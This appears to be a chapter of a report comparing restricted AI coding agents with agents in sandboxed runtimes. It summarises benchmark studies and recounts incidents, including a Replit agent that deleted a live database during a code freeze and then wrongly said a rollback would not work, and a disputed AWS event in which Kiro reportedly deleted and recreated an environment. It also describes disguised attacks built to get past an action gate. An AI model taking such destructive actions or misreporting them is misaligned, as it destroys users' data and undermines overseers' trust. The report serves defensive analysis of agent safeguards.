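An agent can also keep working without making progress. When Cursor tested its sandbox on an internal benchmark, agents often repeated a blocked command without asking for the permission it needed. The company rewrote the shell tool's description and added the restriction that caused the failure to its error messages. Betts and colleagues say that agents then recovered much better and scored significantly higher, but they don't report the scores. These changes altered the model's input, so Cursor did not keep exactly the same agent when it added the sandbox.

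### Blocked attacks and blocked work

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured security and false blocks in one system. A planner drafts each action, a gate judges it, an executor carries out what the gate allows, and an auditor reviews the log. The benchmark's 313 prepared cases include 54 ordinary tasks and 117 working attacks that disguise a forbidden action, for example by writing a file's location in an unusual form.

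| Protection | Disguised attacks that got through | Ordinary tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The last two versions differ only in the sandbox, so the sandbox accounts for the drop from 30.8% to 7.7%. It also caused all the false blocks. The gate allowed work in the workspace and a temporary area, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working folder, so the sandbox blocked some tasks that the gate had approved. Engineers might remove some of these blocks at little risk by also allowing writes to the temporary area. There were six false blocks in 54 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%.

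The sandbox results come from a simulation, which first gave 11 false blocks. Jing found that five of these were read-only commands that the simulation had misclassified as writes. Jing then ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect, but they were not the ones the simulation had predicted. One deleted a file outside the workspace, because the sandbox restricted deletions only on the disk volume that held the workspace. Still, when Jing switched the real sandbox off, 45 of 88 attacks changed from refused to executed, and none changed the other way.

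Jing also tested instructions, which restrict the agent rather than its runtime. Jing told three models to require approval before anything dangerous, then had each judge a sample of the cases. Claude Opus 5 allowed 29 of 30 ordinary tasks but also 53 of 59 disguised attacks, and GPT-6 Astra allowed all 59 attacks. However, Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would approve its own request. This method can therefore count a model as failing when it followed its instructions to ask. If an attentive engineer had answered the requests, fewer attacks would have succeeded.

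The system judged actions that Jing had written in advance, and none of these tests measured whether an agent completed its work. The 11.1% therefore does not show how often an agent would find another way to finish a blocked task.

### Correct repairs that never count as finished

A control can also hold up a task after the agent has done it correctly. In *LoopSkill*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that accepts a step only if the records of the task, the changed files, the report and the review all match. This prevents an agent from getting one version of a file reviewed and submitting another. They tested it on 20 repairs from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, allowing 30 minutes for each run.

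| System | Repairs that passed hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 |
| Agent with a separate reviewer | 11 of 19 |
| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 |

Seven of the 19 LoopSkill runs produced a correct repair, but none of the 19 reached the system's final step, so the system never accepted those repairs as finished. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of liveness, the ability of legitimate work to finish, and they measure it separately from safety, correctness and cost.

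Most of the failures had little to do with programming. In eight runs, the report or its reference to the changed files did not meet the system's requirements. Six failed during set-up, often because of identifiers, three got stuck recovering a lost message, and two broke a rule. Zhao and colleagues conclude that software should fill in these identifiers, since a model will make mistakes when copying long codes between forms. That would make the check easier to pass without weakening it.

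The study is small, and the team cut it from 140 planned runs to 60 after seeing early results, so they call it exploratory. The 30-minute limit also penalises any system that spends time on records. But the team was testing its own product, LoopSkill, so a bias against it is unlikely. On the 19 tasks where both systems had a valid score, the ordinary agent alone succeeded six times and LoopSkill alone never did. The study did not measure how many bad results LoopSkill's checks stopped, so it can't show whether they justified the lower success rate.

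### Unclear instructions

Even a runtime that lets all legitimate work through cannot make up for an unclear request. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 69 operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch or rolling back a release, each in 32 wordings. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action and its target, and in whether they pointed to a contained system or a shared, live one. The agents worked without any approvals.

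Agents changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 27.0–46.3% of runs, depending on the pairing of model and harness. Among runs in which they acted, the range was 55.8–67.8%. How precisely the request named the target mattered most. When it named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs with an action ended safely, compared with only 8.6% for the vaguest wording. Agents were hardly more cautious around live systems, where they acted in 64.0% of runs, than around contained systems, where they acted in 65.5%.

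DeepSeek-v4 in the OpenCode harness completed the most tasks safely (36.8%), but a company that chose it for that reason would also have chosen the pairing that overstepped most often (46.3%). Interruptions can make an agent look less useful than it is, because a question about which database to change may prevent a change to the wrong one. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but in 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a trial run.

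These figures show a limit of sandboxes. Every run took place in an isolated container with restricted network access, and the agents still changed the wrong things inside it. If the shop asks its agent to "remove the old customer table" and there are two candidates, a sandbox cannot identify which one the shop meant. The figures do not predict how often agents cause incidents, because most of the wordings were deliberately vague and stronger models are now available.

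### What the studies compare

A direct test of the two options would compare a restricted agent with the full agent in a controlled runtime on the same tasks. Each study below covers part of that comparison.

| Study | Restricted agent? | Same agent in a controlled runtime? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prompt count | No | Apparently, but with no published method |
| Betts and colleagues | No | Nearly, since Cursor also changed what the model reads |
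| Jing | Instructions only, on a different sample | No, since the actions were prepared in advance |
| Zhao and colleagues | No | Partly, since LoopSkill also added roles and instructions |
| Ji and colleagues | No | No, all agents worked without approvals |
| Davidovich and colleagues | No | Yes, with several security policies |
| Dhuri | A file of rules | Yes, with a gate |

Davidovich and colleagues give the best measure of how much a runtime reduces usefulness, because they held the model and harness fixed and counted completed tasks. Dhuri comes closest to comparing the two options, but did not test the rules alone on the forbidden requests.

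A better trial would randomly assign tasks to a restricted agent, the full agent in a safe runtime, and the full agent without one. It would also record how much time engineers spent on each task, including later repairs. Without these data, a company can't tell whether the full agent is still more useful than a restricted one when the safe runtime lowers its completion rate by ten percentage points.

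### The database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. It then told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually.

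According to SaaStr's own account, Lemkin had given eleven warnings in capital letters but had not realised that development and the live application shared one database. In its messages, the agent attributed its actions to panic over empty query results. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but the shared database explains how a mistake during development could reach live data.

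After instructions failed, Replit's response included a planning-only mode, in which the agent discusses changes without making them. That restriction would have hindered Lemkin little during the freeze, since nobody wanted changes then. But it would have helped only while switched on, and SaaStr doubts that it amounts to a real code freeze.

Replit also changed the runtime by separating the development and live databases. With that separation in place, the same deletion would have destroyed only development data, whether or not a freeze was on, and Lemkin could have kept building with the full agent. Separate databases would not have stopped unwanted code edits, so enforcing a freeze would also require locking the code files.

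Replit's *Development and production databases* describes the current design, in which the agent can change the development database but can only read a copy of the live one. When the user publishes a new version and approves its structural changes, Replit applies them to the live database. The agent therefore still has some authority over live data, because its changes can reach it through publishing.

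### The disputed AWS disruption

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about what caused a disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025. According to The Standard's summary of the newspaper's report, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system used by customers, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. TechTarget notes that the description of that decision came from an anonymous source.

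Amazon attributes the event to user error, in this case a role with misconfigured permissions. It says the disruption affected only one service, a cloud cost-tracking tool, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Amazon also rejects the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS.

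Amazon does not deny that an AI tool was involved but, according to The Decoder, called this a coincidence and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Later reporting has not settled the matter. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents about a later series of incidents first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

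Both explanations of the December event could be right, since an agent can choose a destructive command and a faulty role can let it through. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion whoever proposed it. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production, which could also have caught the mistake.

Limiting Kiro to advice would have helped more if the newspaper's account is right than if Amazon's is, because an engineer might not have chosen to delete the whole environment. If Amazon is right, the engineer would have typed the commands with the same broad role. Public accounts leave out whether the engineer approved the deletion, so it is unclear whether Kiro's default request for authorisation failed or somebody had turned it off.

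### When tests need more than the sandbox contains

Separate databases and narrow roles protect a system only while people keep them in place, and ordinary testing gives people reasons to loosen them. Suppose the shop's tests need a database, an internal service that checks postal addresses, and a private store of software libraries. In a sandbox with no network and no database, those tests all fail, so the agent can edit code but can't find out whether it works. Betts and colleagues found that many commands need unexpected permissions, even for basic test and build steps.

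The shop could put copies of these services inside the sandbox. This keeps the boundary intact, but someone has to maintain the copies, and inaccurate copies can make the test results unreliable. For example, if the copy of the address service accepts every address, the tests will pass even when the agent has broken the address check.

Opening connections to the real services is quicker. An engineer might let the agent reach the whole internal network because the address service is on it, although the live database is on it too. This may seem safe because the agent has no password for the live database. Later, another engineer lets the agent read a settings file that the tests need, and the file contains the password. Each exception was reasonable, but together they give the agent access to the live orders.

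A third choice is to run commands that don't work inside the sandbox outside it, as Anthropic did with add-on tools that had to reach local databases. In OpenAI's internal snapshot, about 7% of actions needed to go beyond the sandbox, but a small share can still include most of the danger. If the shop's sandbox contains 93% of commands and the other 7% includes every command that touches the database, it gives the orders almost no protection.

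Narrower exceptions keep more of the protection. A credential broker can open one internal service at a time, as Cloudflare's does, and a proxy can check each git push, as Dworken and Weller-Davies describe for Claude Code. Similarly, access to a test database can go through an account that works only on that database. Someone has to set up a rule like this for each service, so a tired engineer may open the whole network instead.

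Users may also undo a boundary that they find inconvenient. In a Replit forum thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user calls separate databases "a little annoying" during active development. Another suggests pointing the live application at the development database, which would put the live data back within the agent's reach, as it was when Lemkin lost his database. A few forum posts don't show how common this is, but a company should check that its boundary still exists.

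### One migration, four designs

The shop's migration requires every customer's e-mail address to be unique, and it fails because some customers share one. Repairing it takes correct code and a decision about how to handle the duplicates. Each of the four designs below gives the agent more freedom to test a repair than the one before, but not always more authority over live data.

An advice-only design restricts the agent to reading the code and the error message and suggesting a fix. The agent has no shell or database access, so an engineer does most of the work, running each suggestion, copying the new error back and later applying the migration. The agent cannot damage the orders directly, and it sees customer data only if the engineer pastes some in. But it may need many rounds to find the duplicates, and the engineer can still run a bad suggestion on the wrong database.

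If an engineer approves every change, the agent can keep its shell and connect to the live database. It finds the duplicates at once by reading the customer table, and it can finish the job. However, it has nowhere safe to try a repair, so the first realistic test may be on the live orders. The engineer also has to be present throughout and spot a dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones, which people do badly. Approving changes doesn't stop the agent from leaking data it has already read, unless the runtime treats sending data out as a change.

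A full agent works in a sandbox with its shell and a copy of the database, but no production password. If a repair ruins the copy, the agent can restore it and try again without asking anyone. The engineer receives a migration that works on realistic data, reviews it and runs it. The copy still contains private information, so the sandbox has to block outgoing traffic. The shop could also replace each email address with a code, always using the same code for the same address, so that duplicates remain visible. But this can still hide the fault if the new rule ignores capital letters, because "Anna@example.com" and "anna@example.com" are then duplicates but may receive different codes.

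The copy also goes out of date. Neon, a database company, points out that a live database keeps changing while developers test on a separate version. If two new customers register with the same address after the shop makes its copy, a migration that passed every test can fail on the live data. The engineer then has to deal with the failure in production, using an account that can probably do much more than run this migration.

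The fourth design adds a narrow production step. The agent still works on the copy, but once the engineer approves the migration file, the separate migration service runs it in a transaction. A new duplicate then delays the migration instead of leaving the database half-changed. The engineer approves only that one file and never has to type a command on the live system.

The approval must apply to the exact file and work only once. When Jing added a check of the file's contents just before execution, the block rate for tampering with an approved action rose from 61.3% to 90.3%. An earlier version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval, until Jing made each approval expire after one use. For the shop, a reusable approval could let an agent run a migration twice.

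Replit offers a similar step. It warns about changes that could remove data, lets users test the application on a migrated copy of the live database, and lists new uniqueness rules as changes that need care. Its publishing tool works from the structure of the development database, which can cause trouble when the development and live databases differ on purpose. In another forum thread, *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a user has 84 tables in development and 71 in production, and worries that publishing will try to remove the difference. A service that runs only a reviewed file avoids this problem because the file lists every change.

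The time estimates below are invented. They assume that the repair takes 20 attempts with two changes each, and that an engineer needs five minutes to run each suggestion or 30 seconds to approve each change. They also assume that a careful review takes 15 minutes, applying the migration by hand takes another 15, and a careful final approval in the second design takes ten.

| Design | What the agent finishes | What can still go wrong | What the engineer does | Engineer's time |
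|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | A suggested repair | A wrong suggestion, or a manual mistake on live data | Runs every attempt, then the migration | 115 minutes |
| Approval of every change | The whole job | A harmful command that the engineer approves, or a leak of live data | Approves 40 changes and the final step | 30 minutes |
| Full agent with a copied database | A tested repair | A leak of the copy, an outdated copy, or a manual mistake on live data | Reviews the file and runs it | 30 minutes |
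| The same, with a narrow production step | The whole job | A leak of the copy, a wrong repair that passes review, or a fault in the service | Reviews and approves the file | 15 minutes |

The second and third designs take the same amount of the engineer's time, but the third is more useful because it needs the engineer only at the end, so the agent can work overnight. The second spreads that time over 41 interruptions, and the agent waits whenever the engineer is away.

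Under any of the designs, someone still has to decide what happens to the duplicates. Two accounts with the same address may belong to one person who registered twice, or to a couple who share a mailbox. If the agent guesses and merges them, the migration will run without an error, and the number of orders will stay the same. The engineer will notice only if the agent lists the merged accounts or asks about them first. An instruction to ask is useful here, even though it restricts the agent, because the runtime cannot determine whether the accounts belong to one person.

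The fourth design also takes work to build. If the production service takes 40 hours to build and saves 15 minutes per migration, the shop recovers that time after 160 migrations, or about three years at one a week. Preventing the loss of orders is a better reason to build it. If the shop can't take on the work, it can use a hosting platform that already provides such a service.
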